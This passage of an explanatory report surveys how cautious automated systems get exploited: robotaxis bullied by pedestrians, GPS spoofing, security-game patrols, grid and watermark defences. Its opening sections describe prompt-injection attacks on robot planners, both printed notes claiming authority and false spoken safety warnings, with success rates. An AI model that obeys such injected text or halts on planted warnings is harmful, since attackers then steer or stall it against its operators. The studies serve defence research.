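Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, studied why some models resist prompt injection better than others. They asked three models to plan a sorting task for a robot arm from photographs that included a printed note. The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes worded as ordinary labels never worked, but notes that claimed authority worked more than half the time on GPT-4o and Gemini.

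The models nearly always mentioned the note in their reasoning when an attack succeeded, so the success rate is roughly the product of two probabilities:

success rate ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model obeys, given that it mentions the note)

GPT-4o mentioned 35.1% of the notes and followed 76.7% of those, or about 27% overall. Qwen3-VL-32B mentioned 24.2% and followed 20.7% of those, or about 5% overall. Qwen mentioned fewer notes, but its main advantage was that it usually refused to follow the ones it mentioned. Refusing to follow a note is more useful than failing to notice it, because a robot that fails to notice text will also miss genuine warnings.

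Simple defences cut the success rate by 75% to 100%. Covering all text in the image before the model processed it stopped every attack. This did no harm in this task because the robot had nothing to read, but it would be a poor defence for a robot that handles medicines. Samarakoon and colleagues also found that more explicit instructions from the operator could make attacks more likely to succeed. Gemini was fooled in 41.2% of trials when the operator spelled out the sorting rule, and in 21.3% when the operator only named a destination.

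Text can also delay a robot's decision without changing it, so a correct decision to brake can come too late. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) found wording that made models reason at much greater length about road scenes. The strongest example increased response time 6.96-fold, and printed text increased it up to 4.74-fold.

Vision-language models are commonly vulnerable to misleading text. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which such text reduced the accuracy of 99 models by an average of 26%.

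### Robots that heed every warning

Attackers can exploit a robot's caution with false spoken warnings. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, simulated a home robot that received transcripts of nearby speech, and added short false safety warnings to those transcripts. Across four models with no special defence, the five most effective warnings stopped the robot in an average of 68% of trials.

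Instructing the models to distrust all audio reduced this to 12%, but all four then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. If a robot would otherwise respond to every real warning, and missing one is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the instruction would be worth using only if false warnings outnumbered real ones by roughly 1,700 to one.

The instruction did not always keep the robot working either. One model stopped in only 10% of trials, but in another 88% it acknowledged the warning instead of continuing its task. It often did this even without an attack, so the false warnings accounted for only about 32 percentage points of the disruption.

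Two different warnings stopped the robot more often than the same warning given twice. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treated different warnings as independent evidence of danger. This would be sensible if the warnings came from separate sources, but one attacker supplied both. Grid operators have the same problem when an attacker falsifies several meters so that their readings agree.

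Removing one model's safety training barely changed the attack success rate, which rose from 13.8% to 14.5%. In that model, at least, the weakness seems to come from a general tendency to follow instructions. Steinberg and Gal tested only defences written into the model's instructions, and recommend checking who is speaking before the words reach the model.

### False positions in the air and at sea

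Spoofing affects vehicles on a large scale outside the laboratory mainly through satellite navigation. Since 2023, false signals have given many airliners near conflict zones wrong positions. Armed forces use these signals mainly against drones and missiles, so the airliners are usually not the intended targets.

False positions can trigger a safety response unrelated to the original target. An airliner's terrain-warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. If the position is wrong, the system may issue a pull-up warning when there is no high ground nearby. Pilots train to obey this warning immediately, because a delay could be fatal if the warning is real.

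OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and other flight staff, reported in September 2024 that spoofing was affecting about 1,500 flights a day, up from about 300 in January. It warned that repeated false alarms were reducing crews' trust in terrain warnings. A crew that has learned to dismiss terrain warnings may also dismiss a real one, even long after the spoofing has stopped.

Interference with satellite navigation has also affected ships. In 2017, at least 20 ships in the Black Sea received positions that placed them at an airport. In May 2025, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea, and maritime analysts blamed interference with its satellite navigation. Ships broadcast their positions to one another, so a false position can also mislead other crews.

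Driverless cars generally depend less on satellite navigation than aircraft do, because they can compare what their cameras and lidar detect with a detailed map. The aviation figures are therefore a poor guide to how often spoofing would succeed against a car.

### What has worked on the road

Altered traffic signs are the only attack on driverless technology described here that researchers have repeated on several production cars, and most of those attempts failed. Those cars had driver-assistance systems and were not robotaxis. The lidar attack worked on a research vehicle, the sign-reading attacks worked on a small robot and on images, and the planner and voice attacks worked in simulation.

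Commercial fleets may be vulnerable despite the gap. Their owners keep the software private, which makes attacks harder to design but also prevents outsiders from testing it properly. An attacker does not need a method that works on every make of car, since all the cars in a fleet may run the same software.

None of these studies records a malicious spoofing attack on a robotaxi in service. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a company may not be able to tell why a car braked, or may not publish the cause. But someone who only wants to stop a robotaxi has little reason to develop a spoofing attack when standing in front of the car is enough, as it was on Mission Street.

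## Do people exploit cautious vehicles on real streets?

People do take advantage of cars that always give way, although it is unclear how often. In experiments, volunteers often exploit a cooperative machine more readily than a cooperative person. On the street, people have stopped driverless cars for fun, in protest and to harass a passenger. The street evidence is mostly short videos and news reports, which show how the car responds but not how many rides are affected.

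### A game of chicken that the car always loses

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies the game to a pedestrian and a car at a crosswalk. Pedestrians today usually let the car go first, even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted and a pedestrian would be hurt far worse in a collision. A driverless car is never drunk or distracted, and its makers program it to obey the law, so a pedestrian can safely step out in front of it as long as it has room to brake.

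Suppose crossing first saves a pedestrian g seconds, being hit would be as bad as losing C seconds, and the car fails to yield with probability p. Stepping out is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × g > p × C

If g is 10 seconds and C is ten million seconds, stepping out is worthwhile only if p is below about one in a million. Few pedestrians could be that sure a human driver would yield. If yielding is certain, p is zero, so stepping out is worthwhile however little time it saves.

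In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) modelled both the car and the pedestrian. They found that if the two can signal their intentions only by their positions, the best strategy for each includes some chance of letting a collision happen. A car that never lets one happen cannot make a pedestrian wait. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) call the result the *freezing robot problem*, in which people learn that a robot always yields, so it makes little or no progress.

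These models leave out most of what restrains people in traffic, such as manners, the law and the presence of a passenger. Modelers can add some of these as penalties. For example, a one-in-1,000 chance of a fine worth 10,000 seconds of a pedestrian's time would cancel out a saving of 10 seconds. A robotaxi's cameras make it easier to identify someone afterwards, but this deters people only if they expect the police or the company to look for them.

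Pedestrians also need to know which cars are driverless. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reported Millard-Ball's caveat that pedestrians may be unable to tell during a gradual rollout, so they may keep waiting as they do now. This is a good reason to doubt the prediction for privately owned cars that look like any others, but it applies much less to robotaxis, which usually have obvious sensors and often have no one in the driver's seat.

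Not every case of exploitation is an attack. Millard-Ball thought cities might welcome streets where pedestrians have the advantage over cars, even if car travel became slower. Someone who crosses early to save a few seconds delays the passengers by a few seconds. The concern for infrastructure is people who keep a car stopped or stop many cars at once.

### Experiments with cooperative machines

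The pedestrian game assumes that people will take an advantage once they notice it. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues tested this in *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), using nine online experiments in which participants played games for small sums against another person or an AI.

In one game, the first player could stop at 30 points each or trust the second player to decide. The second player could then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. 75% of second players chose the equal split when the first player was human, but only 34% did when it was an AI. Participants had expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a person would, so distrust does not explain the difference.

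Players did not seem to be trying to outscore the AI either. In a game where refusing to cooperate would put a player ahead of the AI but earn the player fewer points than cooperating, 80% cooperated with the AI and 86% with a person, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In another game, people who exploited a kind partner felt less guilty if the partner was an AI.

The effect was smaller in chicken, the game most like a meeting in traffic. Players received 70 points each if both yielded and nothing if neither did. If only one yielded, that player received 20 and the other 100. 69% of participants yielded to a person and 56% to an AI. Because Karpus and colleagues had programmed the AI to copy human behaviour, it yielded about 69% of the time. Refusing to yield to it therefore earned an average of 69 points, compared with about 55 for yielding. More than half the participants still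 yielded to the AI, perhaps because they did not want to risk getting nothing. Karpus and colleagues found more cooperation when they repeated the game during the COVID-19 pandemic. They attributed the increase partly to weaker exploitation of the AI and partly to greater caution in general.

The results also vary by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) ran two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with US data. In the trust game, 56% of Japanese second players cooperated with an AI, compared with 34% of Americans. Japanese participants who exploited an AI also reported more guilt, an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

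The study's evidence is too weak to support its claim that exploitation of AI is absent in Japan. Japanese second players cooperated less with an AI than with a person (56% versus 66%), and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference of the size it observed across the two games. There is better evidence that Japanese participants exploited the AI less than Americans did, although it comes mainly from the trust game.

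### Punishing the bully

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, used an online game that looks more like driving. Each participant drove a car towards a one-lane bridge while a virtual self-driving car approached from the other side. The car that started closer had the right of way. Participants played 20 rounds, earning 13 cents for each crossing minus one cent for every two seconds they took. The researchers counted it as bullying if a participant forced the self-driving car back off the bridge when that car had the right of way, or blocked it until time ran out.

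For 18 participants, the self-driving car was always cautious. For the other 37, it was cautious until the participant bullied it, then punished them in the next round by crossing very slowly, so that they could earn no more than two cents. If they behaved in that round, it went back to cooperating. The punishment policy, adapted from the idea of a Stackelberg game, gives the car the best result it can get while keeping the bully's earnings below a set limit. It delays the bully but does not put anyone in danger.

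Most participants in both groups tried bullying at least once. All 16 who bullied the cautious car did it again, compared with 17 of the 31 who bullied the punishing one. People seem to have known they were driving unfairly, since only 32% of those who faced the cautious car described their own driving as fair.

The punishing car also sounded its horn, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the punishment from that of the noise. Without the horn, participants did not understand why the car behaved that way. For the policy to work on a real street, the car would have to meet the same person again and recognise them, and its slow crossing would delay everyone behind it. Punishment by delay also cannot deter an adversary who wants to hold up traffic.

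### From games to traffic

People are probably less willing to step in front of a car than these games suggest, because a pedestrian risks being killed, whereas a participant risks losing a few cents. They may also care more about delaying a robotaxi than the games suggest, because it may have a passenger, whereas the AI's points in the original trust and chicken games benefited nobody.

Soni and Fox came closer to real traffic by having 27 volunteers each cross 20 times in front of a small self-driving vehicle that sometimes yielded and sometimes did not. The pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts. Their behaviour best fitted a model in which pedestrians treat a collision as only as bad as a three-second delay. That figure is weak evidence about real roads, because the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and a person on board could cut its power.

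The operator made three emergency stops during the experiment. The pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. The theory predicts this behaviour, but at most three of the 27 volunteers showed it.

Exploitation can also make roads more dangerous. *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2022) models drivers who learn from experience whether aggression benefits them. In the model, if automated cars always yield, the share of human drivers who cooperate falls towards zero. In simulations of two vehicles meeting on a narrow road, the risk when one driver pushed ahead was about 40% higher than when both held back under one set of assumptions, and 26% higher under another. Under two other sets the risk was lower, which can happen when an aggressive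 driver quickly settles who goes first.

However, in a survey reported in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (2025), pedestrians said they would be more cautious with automated vehicles than with manual ones in two of three situations. The survey suggests the third may be an exception because people expect automated vehicles to follow traffic rules more strictly. These are stated intentions, and people may become less cautious as they see more driverless cars stop.

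*Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) found that pedestrians usually stepped aside for delivery robots, which honked or asked to be let through. A small robot is much less dangerous than a car, so under the simple pedestrian game people would be expected to exploit it more. That they moved anyway suggests that politeness and a clear signal can matter as much as fear of injury, at least when the person has no reason to stop the machine.

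### Cones, videos and blocked cars

People were testing how driverless cars would react to them before robotaxis became common. Herger (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot*, recalls a series of videos from the founder of the robotaxi company Cruise that showed people jumping in front of autonomous cars.

In July 2023, activists from the group Safe Street Rebel found that they could stop driverless cars in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on them. The group opposed an expansion of robotaxi services that state regulators were about to vote on. The cars generally stayed where they were until someone removed the cone. Waymo called the protest vandalism and said it would report interference to the police. Regulators approved the expansion that August.

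The activists wanted the cars to stop, as did the men who harassed the passenger on Mission Street in 2024. The pedestrian game does not explain the activists' behaviour, because they were not trying to cross the road sooner. Making it slower or less convenient to step in front of a car would have little effect on people who want the car to stop.

In September 2026, a video showed a man repeatedly jumping in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. According to Carscoops' *PSA* (2026), the car stopped every time, and a driver stuck behind it changed lanes to pass. A report from the Shenzhen news site 深圳新闻网, *美国男子伸脚、跳跃 反复逼停无人驾驶出租车* (2026), placed the incident in Austin and said the car ended up stopped in the middle of the road with its hazard lights on. Carscoops does not mention that ending, and both reports rely on footage from the internet. The footage is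 reasonable evidence that the car could detect and stop for a person who appeared suddenly, and it also shows that one person could exploit this response repeatedly.

Other drivers take advantage of cautious cars too. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), passengers described cars that yielded too readily and often braked hard. The study found that cautious driving let other vehicles cut in, and one participant said drivers in Wuhan would not necessarily yield. Cutting in may be the most common form of exploitation, since it saves the other driver time and rarely makes the news. Millard-Ball expected automated cars to do the same to one another, because each could rely on the other to brake.

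Waymo has reported more than 14 million trips for 2025, but there is no good public count of deliberate obstructions, so it is hard to say how often they happen per trip. If people obstructed one trip in 10,000, passengers would rarely experience it, but the company would face about 1,400 cases a year, or nearly four a day.

The harm from each stop also varies greatly. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites at least 55 reports by San Francisco's emergency responders of robotaxis interfering with their work, a figure that later rose to 74. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) lists a case, raised at a 2024 hearing, in which a driverless car blocked emergency vehicles responding to a mass shooting. Neither source attributes these cases to people deliberately stopping the cars, but the cases show why obstruction can be serious even if it is rare.

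### When many cars respond at once

A person standing in the road normally stops one robotaxi and the traffic behind it, but someone who can trigger the same response across a fleet can cause much more disruption.

In 2025, a San Francisco software engineer organised about 50 people to order Waymo cars to the same street at the same time. None of them got in. By the organiser's account, the cars left after about ten minutes, and Waymo charged each person a small no-show fee and stopped offering rides nearby until the next morning. The prank was a form of staging, since the orders were real. Suspending service contained the problem, but it also prevented residents from ordering Waymo rides.

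A much larger disruption happened without an attacker. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic signals across a large part of San Francisco. Many Waymo cars stopped at junctions, adding to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up and some cars waited too long for an answer.

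Asking for help is a sensible policy for one uncertain car, but the whole fleet relies on the same small group of people to answer. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10, so every car gets a quick reply. If a power cut raises the number to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. The operator could hire more staff, which costs money every day to prepare for a rare event, or let cars cross dark signals without asking, which adds some risk at each junction.

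Fleets have also stopped together for other reasons. *When Stopping Fails* lists one case in which vehicles clustered in traffic lanes and could not clear the road, and another in which bad weather led them to stop where they obstructed traffic. For the weather case, it recommends that cars pull over where they will not block lanes or ramps. This would also limit the harm an adversary could do by triggering a stop, provided the car had room to move, but it would not help a car with someone standing in front of it.

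An adversary would find it much harder to reproduce a citywide power cut than to block one car, but the outage revealed a limit that testing one car at a time would not show. A response that is safe for each vehicle can overload the staff or the streets when hundreds of vehicles make it at once, as with the power plants in the Spanish blackout.

### What companies and the law have done

After the power cut, Waymo said it would give its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and said it was revising them to suit its current size. In 2025, the company told reporters that it had been making its cars drive more assertively because busy streets required it. An assertive car gives other drivers less chance to push in, but it still has to stop for a person standing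 in its way.

Tesla may have tried to deter the people responsible. 瓦砾村夫 (2026), in *Cybercab开出第一张罚单*, a personal column on a Chinese news portal, reports that a blogger who had provoked a Cybercab posted a notice banning him from Tesla's robotaxis for seven days for unsafe behaviour. The column is weak evidence, and it is unclear whether the blogger was the man in the clip that Carscoops described. If the report is correct, the ban resembles Cooper and colleagues' punishment but does not hold up traffic. However, it works only on customers whom Tesla can identify.

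The law is clearer when someone damages a car than when someone only stands in front of it. In 2024, San Francisco prosecutors charged a person accused of slashing the tyres of 17 Waymo cars, and Waymo sued for damages. Standing in front of a car leaves no damage to prove, and both the police and the car may find it hard to tell a person doing it on purpose from an ordinary pedestrian.

California forbids pedestrians to delay traffic unnecessarily in a crosswalk. Since 2023, however, state law has generally allowed police to stop someone for breaking pedestrian rules only if there is an immediate danger of a collision. Police may therefore have weaker grounds to stop someone who obstructs a car that reliably brakes, because its braking makes a collision less likely.

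Millard-Ball suggested that cities wanting to keep traffic moving could enforce jaywalking laws more strictly, remove crosswalks or fence off the road. These measures would restrict everyone on foot to deter the few who abuse a car's caution, and a determined adversary could still get around a fence. A narrower law could penalise anyone who deliberately detains an occupied vehicle, with or without a driver. It would cover the Mission Street incident without penalising people who simply cross early, although prosecutors would still have to prove intent.

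## Does random behaviour protect a system?

Bans and penalties deter only people whom an operator or a court can identify. An operator could instead make the system harder to predict, so that nobody can count on the response they want. Randomness protects a defender who cannot guard everything, as long as the attacker cannot see each choice in time to exploit it. But a random failure to stop can kill someone, so randomness is much harder to justify in the safety response itself.

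### One patrol and two sites

In a *security game*, a defender spreads limited resources over several targets and an attacker chooses where to strike. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) explains that much of this research uses Stackelberg games, in which the defender commits to a mixed strategy and the attacker studies it before choosing a target.

Suppose one patrol has to protect two sites, worth 6 and 3 to the defender. An attack fails if the site is guarded; otherwise, the defender loses the site's full value. If the patrol always guards the first site, the attacker goes to the second and the defender loses 3.

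The patrol can instead guard the first site with probability p and the second the rest of the time. An attack on the first site then costs 6 × (1 − p) on average, and an attack on the second costs 3 × p. The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the defender should make them equal:

6 × (1 − p) = 3 × p, which gives p = 2/3

The average loss is now 2 whichever site the attacker chooses, so knowing the probabilities doesn't help the attacker.

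Knowing the day's choice does help an attacker, who can then always go to the empty site. The defender loses 3 on two days out of three and 6 on the third, an average of 4.

| Patrol plan | Average loss if the attacker knows only the plan | Average loss if the attacker also learns the day's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard the first site | 3 | 3 |
| Guard the first site with probability 2/3 | 2 | 4 |

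The defender can therefore publish the probabilities but has to keep each day's choice secret. If the attacker learns that choice on a fraction q of days, the random patrol loses 2 + 2q on average, so it beats the fixed patrol only if q is below one half.

*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) points out that the security systems then in use were designed for attackers who never see any part of the random draw. In its example, two guards protect four targets, and the defender breaks even on average if the attacker sees none of the draw. If the attacker can see whether one particular target has a guard, the defender's average result falls to −4/3 when the guards cover the targets in two fixed pairs. Varying the pairs, without changing how often each target has a guard, improves the result to −8/9. Under the best plan, which achieves −1/3, the defender always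 guards the target the attacker can see, so looking at it reveals nothing, and randomises only among the others.

### Patrols at airports, ports and stations

Several American agencies have used schedules based on security games, and *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) lists the main ones. Los Angeles International Airport has used a program called ARMOR since 2007 to choose where police set up road checkpoints and when dogs patrol the terminals. In 2009, the Federal Air Marshal Service began using a similar program to assign marshals to flights. The Coast Guard has also used one to plan patrols in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports.

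Years of use show that these schedules are workable, but provide little evidence about whether they prevent attacks. Terrorist attacks are so rare that an airport could go for decades without one under almost any schedule. Researchers also cannot run controlled experiments on real terrorists. According to Kraus, the only one of these systems with a true field evaluation was TRUSTS, which scheduled patrols on the Los Angeles metro.

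Fare evasion suited an experiment because it happens every day. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) recounts that the first schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers, who then could not follow the rest of the plan. The researchers rebuilt the program to allow for interruptions and tested it over 21 days in 2013. Patrols using the new schedules caught significantly more fare evaders than patrols working the usual way.

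This is good evidence that the new schedules put officers in better places, but weaker evidence that randomness helped. Kraus, who worked on the project, says the competing schedules were also random, with officers adding their own knowledge of where evasion was happening. The test therefore compared two kinds of random patrol, not a random patrol with a fixed one. It also counted people caught, which does not show how many others bought a ticket because they could not predict where officers would be.

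Fare inspectors can also conceal where a random draw has sent them by working out of uniform. In December 2016, inspectors on buses in Münster, Germany, switched to civilian clothing, according to *Visible or Covert?* (2026). Passengers who don't recognise an inspector boarding won't know to get off. The same study describes a more recent proposal for inspections inside stations, in which the operator picks each day's schedule at random from a set, with a given probability for each schedule.

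Concealment has a disadvantage, though, because the defender can build a reputation only for what outsiders can see. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) considers a defender some of whose actions look alike to outsiders. Outsiders can learn how often the defender chooses each visible option, but they have no reason to believe a promise about choices they cannot distinguish. In one example game, the defender earns 6.5 with full commitment, 3.5 when outsiders can tell only some of its actions apart, and 2 when they can observe nothing. An operator's published odds can therefore deter attackers only if outsiders have some way to check them later.

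### When the attacker misjudges the odds

The two-site game is *zero-sum*, meaning the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. An attacker who misjudges the patrol's odds cannot increase the defender's loss, which averages 2 whichever site is attacked. But Korzhyk and colleagues say the games behind the deployed systems are not zero-sum, because the two sides value targets differently.

To see why this matters, suppose instead that the attacker finds the two sites equally attractive, while the defender still values them at 6 and 3. The attacker then goes to whichever site is less likely to be patrolled. In theory, the defender should guard the first site exactly half the time, which leaves the attacker with no preference. The standard model assumes that an indifferent attacker picks the target the defender would rather lose, which here is the second site, with an average loss of 1.5.

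A real attacker would estimate the odds from a limited number of days. About half the time, the first site would look less protected, and the defender loses an average of 3 from an attack there. Across many attackers, the defender would lose an average of about 2.25, more than the 2 it would lose under the original plan.

Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, proved that this problem is general. In most non-zero-sum games, an optimal commitment that requires randomness stops being optimal if the attacker's observations are even slightly inaccurate. They propose moving the odds a little away from the point where the attacker is indifferent. In the example, the defender could guard the first site 55% of the time. The defender then loses 1.65 instead of 1.5 when the attacker responds as intended, but a damaging misjudgement by the attacker becomes less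 likely. They show that the defender's result approaches the ideal as the attacker gathers more observations. They also found that misleading the attacker about the odds gains the defender little.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) strengthened the criticism in *Pure or Unstable*. They showed that if a game's payoffs are drawn from a continuous random distribution, then with probability one the defender's best commitment is either a fixed action or an unstable random strategy. A strategy is unstable if the attacker has another equally good reply that leaves the defender worse off. The result doesn't apply to zero-sum games, so the original two-site plan is unaffected. They also showed that the defender's extra loss from such a reply is unlikely to be negligible when the payoffs vary widely.

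Their result is a warning against using the exact optimum. A defender can usually get close to the same payoff with slightly different odds, but Bulinski and colleagues note that odds too close to the unstable point still leave the defender exposed to an attacker who makes small mistakes. A defender who does not know what the attacker wants could return to guarding the first site two-thirds of the time. That plan loses 2 on average whatever the attacker believes, which is 0.35 more than the 55% plan loses when it works as intended. An operator of a power grid or a railway rarely knows an attacker's preferences, so the extra loss is probably worth accepting.

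Attackers may also strike without watching first. Korzhyk and colleagues found that, in a large class of security games, a strategy that is best against an attacker who watches first is also a best response to one who doesn't. The airport checkpoints belong to this class. Air marshals may not, because a marshal who flies out must also fly back, and so cannot cover only one of the two flights. In their simulated games, exceptions to this result were very rare, but became common when the attacker could hit several targets at once.

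### Changing the grid so that an attacker's model goes stale

An intruder needs an accurate model of the grid to forge measurements that pass the control room's consistency check. *Moving target defence* changes the grid so that the intruder's model becomes outdated. Some transmission lines have devices that adjust their *reactance*, a property that helps determine how power divides between lines. Two parallel lines with equal reactance share the power evenly. If the operator raises the reactance of one line by half, it carries 40% of the power and the other carries 60%, so readings forged to fit an even split no longer agree with the genuine readings.

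Early designs for moving-target defense chose at random which power lines to change and by how much. Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids*, tested 500 random changes on a simulated 14-node grid. They counted a change as effective if it gave at least 90% of previously undetectable attacks at least a 90% chance of raising an alarm. Fewer than 10% met this standard. The changes may have failed partly because they were small, since the study followed earlier work in keeping them within 2% of the optimum.

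Changes that Lakshminarayana and Yau designed to expose attacks worked far better. With a large enough change, 97% of the attacks had more than a 95% chance of raising an alarm. But moving power away from its cheapest routes costs money. In one simulated evening hour, increasing the share of attacks that the grid would probably detect from 80% to 90% raised the extra operating cost from 0.96% to 2.31%. The cost was lower when demand was low, because the lines had spare capacity.

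Lakshminarayana and Yau compare this cost to an insurance premium, which the operator pays whether or not anyone attacks. They cite estimates that an undetected attack could raise the cost of generation by up to 28%. At that rate, a premium of 2.31% saves money overall only if such an attack would otherwise be under way more than about 8% of the time. Few operators are under attack that much of the time, so the main reason to pay the premium is to prevent rarer and more serious harm, such as an attack that makes lines disconnect.

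A designed change can also be predictable. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, point out that most current methods calculate a single plan for each state of the grid. When similar conditions return, the operator uses the same or nearly the same plan, so an attacker can learn it from earlier uses. Xiao and Weng trained a generative model to propose several good plans for the same conditions. In simulations of grids with 118 and 300 nodes, the model's plans scored higher on a combined measure of detection and cost than those of earlier methods, and it needed about a tenth of the computing time.

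Choosing at random from a list of good plans avoids both problems, since every plan on the list works and the attacker cannot tell which one is in use. Operators may also welcome having several plans because the adjustable devices have other jobs, such as controlling power flows, and the ones a single plan needs may be busy.

Random behaviour does not protect equipment from an intruder who can command it directly. The intruders who attacked Polish energy sites in December 2025 did not rely on forged measurements, so changing the reactance of the lines would not have stopped them.

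### A random signal that proves readings are live

In a *replay attack*, an intruder records a plant's normal readings and plays them back to the control room while tampering with the equipment. The readings look right because they were once genuine. *Physical watermarking* reveals the attack by adding a small random signal to the controller's commands. Live equipment responds to the signal, so its sensor readings show a slight matching change, whereas recorded readings reflect only an earlier signal and don't match the current one.

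In a simple version, the controller nudges each command slightly up or down according to a coin toss. Without sensor noise, a recording would match ten tosses in a row only about one time in 1,000. Real sensors are noisy, so the monitor needs more tosses or larger nudges. As with the patrol, the operator can publish the odds of the toss but must keep the results secret while the signal is in use.

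Larger nudges disturb the process more. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) describes the watermark as essentially a disturbance that inevitably worsens control. Engineers often measure this by combining how far a process strays from its target with how much effort the controller uses. In one example from *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016), the watermark raised that combined figure by 40%.

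The type of watermark also affects control performance and detection speed. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) simulated a system whose control cost was 0.79 without a watermark and 1.04 with a standard random one, an increase of 32%. A watermark that varied a time delay raised the control cost by only 10%, to 0.87, and detected the replay faster. These percentages do not translate directly into money or lost production, because they depend on how the engineers weigh accuracy against control effort.

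Tests on a physical water-treatment testbed show the same trade-off. *Time Constant* (2024) found that a strong watermark was easy to tell apart from replayed data, while a weak one was hard to tell by eye from ordinary noise.

One way to reduce the disturbance to control is to strengthen the watermark only when something looks wrong. In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) trained a system to do this for machine tools. In tests on an emulated industrial controller, a simulated mechanical system and a physical motor, it detected replay attacks faster than other watermarking methods and disturbed control less. However, someone could trigger the stronger watermark by raising a false suspicion. Aftabi and colleagues say the watermark needs a safe upper limit, which would also restrict the harm done this way.

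Watermarking does not make the plant's safety response unpredictable. The shutdown logic still responds the same way to the same readings, and the random signal only helps establish whether those readings are live. Watermarking would not help against a staged situation, because the readings would be live.

### Random defences in machine learning

Many researchers have tried to protect learned policies with randomness, for example by adding noise to an image before a model classifies it. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) applied randomness both in training and in use, and reported that this made intrusion detection and spam filtering models harder to evade.

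Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argued that designers should avoid randomness where they can, mainly because an attacker can keep trying. If a detector makes a fresh random choice each time and catches a given input with probability p, it catches that input N times in a row with probability p^N. At p = 90%, it has only a 35% chance of catching ten attempts in a row. A fixed version of the same detector makes its random choice once, in advance, and then gives the same result for that input every time, so it has a 90% chance of catching all ten attempts.

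Fixing the choice does not reduce the average number of successful attacks, which is one in every ten attempts for both detectors. The random detector spreads these successes out, so most persistent attackers get at least one, while the fixed detector gives one attacker in ten a method that always works. Randomness is therefore worse for the defender when an attacker needs only one success, as someone who wants to shut down a plant once may. It is less clearly worse when the harm comes from repeating an attack every day.

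Lucas and colleagues also compared random and fixed versions of three published defences for image classifiers. Two were about equally robust in either version. The third classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise each time, but only 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Rotating through three fixed patterns eliminated this difference. Most of the defences' protection came from cleaning up the image or combining several guesses, neither of which requires unpredictability.

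Later work has mostly supported them. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general way to convert random classifiers into fixed ones with similar robustness, and notes that critical decisions call for the same output on the same input. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a strong new attack almost completely defeated most of the fixed defences it was tried on, but had much less success against random ones. The paper suggests that randomness disrupts the search for weaknesses, so tests of random defences miss many that exist.

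This obstruction should also slow down a real attacker who uses the same search methods. But an operator who sees a good test result cannot tell whether the defence is strong or the testers missed its weaknesses. The KataGo program's long record before anyone exploited it was similarly ambiguous.

The arguments for random patrols and against random classifiers conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different attackers. In the patrol game, the attacker strikes once, and an attempt on a guarded site may end in arrest. Lucas and colleagues assume that attempts take little effort and carry no risk. A saboteur at a power plant is closer to the attacker in the patrol game if each attempt may set off an alarm. Someone stepping in front of driverless cars is closer to the attacker that Lucas and colleagues assume.

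### Should a car sometimes refuse to yield?

In the pedestrian game, a little random behaviour seems to stop people from exploiting cautious cars. In the earlier example, a pedestrian should wait if the car fails to yield more often than about once in a million encounters. In theory, a company could program a tiny chance of not braking, and pedestrians would stop stepping out, so almost nobody would be hurt.

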